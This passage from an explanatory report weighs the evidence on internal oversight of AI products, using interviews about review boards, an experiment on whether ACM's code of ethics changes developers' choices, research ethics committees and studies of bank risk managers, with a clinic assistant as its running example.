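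Almost every interviewee struggled to define success, and none could give a threshold above which a board counted as successful. Some organisations counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, and one finance interviewee pointed to the absence of public failures. These measures are easy to collect but can mislead, since a lenient board will approve more products and a careless one may avoid scandal for years by luck.

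One interviewee said responsible AI workers were often among the first to lose their jobs because companies judged them by measures designed for programmers. Someone who prevents a faulty launch may have written no code that month, and their contribution is hard to demonstrate because the failure never happened.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective approaches to internal oversight. Their interviews are good evidence that people who work on AI value these boards, much as the interviews with ethics workers are good evidence about the pressure from product teams. Only one of the eight boards Hadley and colleagues studied was at a large technology company, so their interviews are weak evidence about that sector. They also can't show how many harmful products the boards stopped, because the organisations mostly didn't know.

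### Do ethics rules change what developers decide?

Many ethics boards begin by writing principles, which help only if they change what engineers do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has this effect. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, many adapted from an online forum for programmers. In one, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late to finish the work.

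All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the dilemmas, for students or professionals. On the hard-drive question, 84% of the professionals who had seen the code chose to stay late (41 of 49), as did 84% of those who had not (47 of 56).

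The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though. With about 50 professionals in each group, it was likely to detect a difference on a single dilemma only if the gap was roughly 27 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered at the company, which may have made their answers more careful. Nobody faced a real deadline or a manager who wanted the product. McNamara and colleagues noted that experiments in other fields had produced mixed results: several found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and others found no effect.

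News stories may have more influence than rules. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars appear cleaner during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would build the cheating software, but some of the other students said they would. The researchers didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so the students who mentioned it may already have been more careful. Still, a board could easily try teaching engineers about past failures as well as giving them principles.

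The experiment gives reason to doubt the value of a board that only publishes principles, but it has little bearing on a board that reviews test results and can stop a launch. The evidence that boards change decisions at AI companies still comes from individual cases, such as the two formal delays at OpenAI.

### Research ethics committees

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* recommended research ethics committees as a partial model for AI companies. Hadley and colleagues describe these committees as proven to make research safer for the people who take part, but none of their interviewees thought such a committee was enough to oversee AI. Six interviewees named specific limits: the committees deal with research and are little known in industry, they often exempt projects that use existing data, and they aren't set up to monitor a system for years after its release.

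Each of these gaps could apply to the clinic assistant, because it is a commercial product, its developers tested it on old messages, and its summaries may change whenever the company updates the underlying model. One health organisation in the study used both kinds of review and kept them entirely separate.

When several hospitals take part in one study, each hospital's ethics committee may review the same plan, which lets researchers compare the decisions. An AI product usually goes to a single board, so nobody learns whether another group of sensible people would have decided differently. A company could make the same comparison by splitting its board into two panels and giving both the same files.

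Even a seemingly high rate of agreement between the panels could be mostly due to chance. If each panel independently approved 80% of launches at random, they would still agree 68% of the time, because both would approve 64% of the products and both would reject 4%. An agreement rate of 70% would therefore be barely better than chance. High agreement also would not prove that the panels were right. If the applied team left the missed chest pain out of the file, both panels would probably approve the assistant.

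### Strong risk managers at banks

Banks have employed internal risk managers for decades, and researchers can compare dozens of banks using the same financial measures. Traders, like product managers, can earn more by taking risks, and the people who are supposed to restrain them work for the same company. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

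One study used a six-part index to measure how much power each bank's risk managers had. Four parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the directors' risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee. About 81% of the yearly records showed a chief risk officer, but only about 21% showed one among the five best-paid executives.

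The researchers measured a bank's risk by averaging its share price losses on the worst 5% of days each year. For a typical bank, the average loss was 4.7%. For a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary gap between banks, the loss was 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method, or roughly 4.1% to 4.4%. Banks with stronger risk managers before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during 2007 and 2008.

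One objection is that cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give risk managers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. After further statistical tests, they thought that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they accepted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

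### When a law made banks add risk committees

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test. It required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them, but others added them because the law required it, which helps to answer the objection about cautious banks.

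*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared the change in risk at banks that had to add a risk committee or chief risk officer with the change at banks that already had one. It also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither method showed that a risk committee reduced risk. One gave weak evidence that adding a chief risk officer increased it.

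Risk fell after the law passed, but it fell at the other banks too. Anyone who looked only at the banks with new committees would have wrongly credited the committees. An AI company could make the same mistake if it set up a board, saw fewer incidents the following year and ignored an improvement in the underlying models.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power and experience the overseers had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the committee or officer existed. A bank can give someone the title the law requires and then ignore them. If the same is true of AI companies, we learn very little from the 52% figure for central councils, and it would be more useful to know what council members earn, whom they report to and how often they meet. But the later study has the stronger design, so the benefits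 of a powerful risk manager are less certain than the first set of figures suggests.

Earlier research on banks, which Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise, is just as mixed. One study found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the directors gave shareholders better returns in 2007 and 2008. Another concluded that voluntary risk committees were largely symbolic. A third found that banks took on more risk through derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer, possibly because executives felt the appointment had made them safe. This resembles the worry that engineers will look less hard for faults once a board exists.

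### How far the bank evidence applies to AI

The comparison with banks is useful for understanding internal politics but less useful for measuring harm. When a bank takes a foolish risk, its own shareholders lose money and its share price falls, but if the clinic assistant omits a symptom, the harm falls on a patient and the company's share price may not change. A study that judged AI boards by share prices would therefore mostly measure danger to investors.

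The methods that worked on 94 banks also need more companies than the few that build the most advanced models. Companies that make ordinary AI products would be better to study, because there are hundreds of them and many already have a council. They would need to record the same things in the same way, including the launches that their boards never saw.
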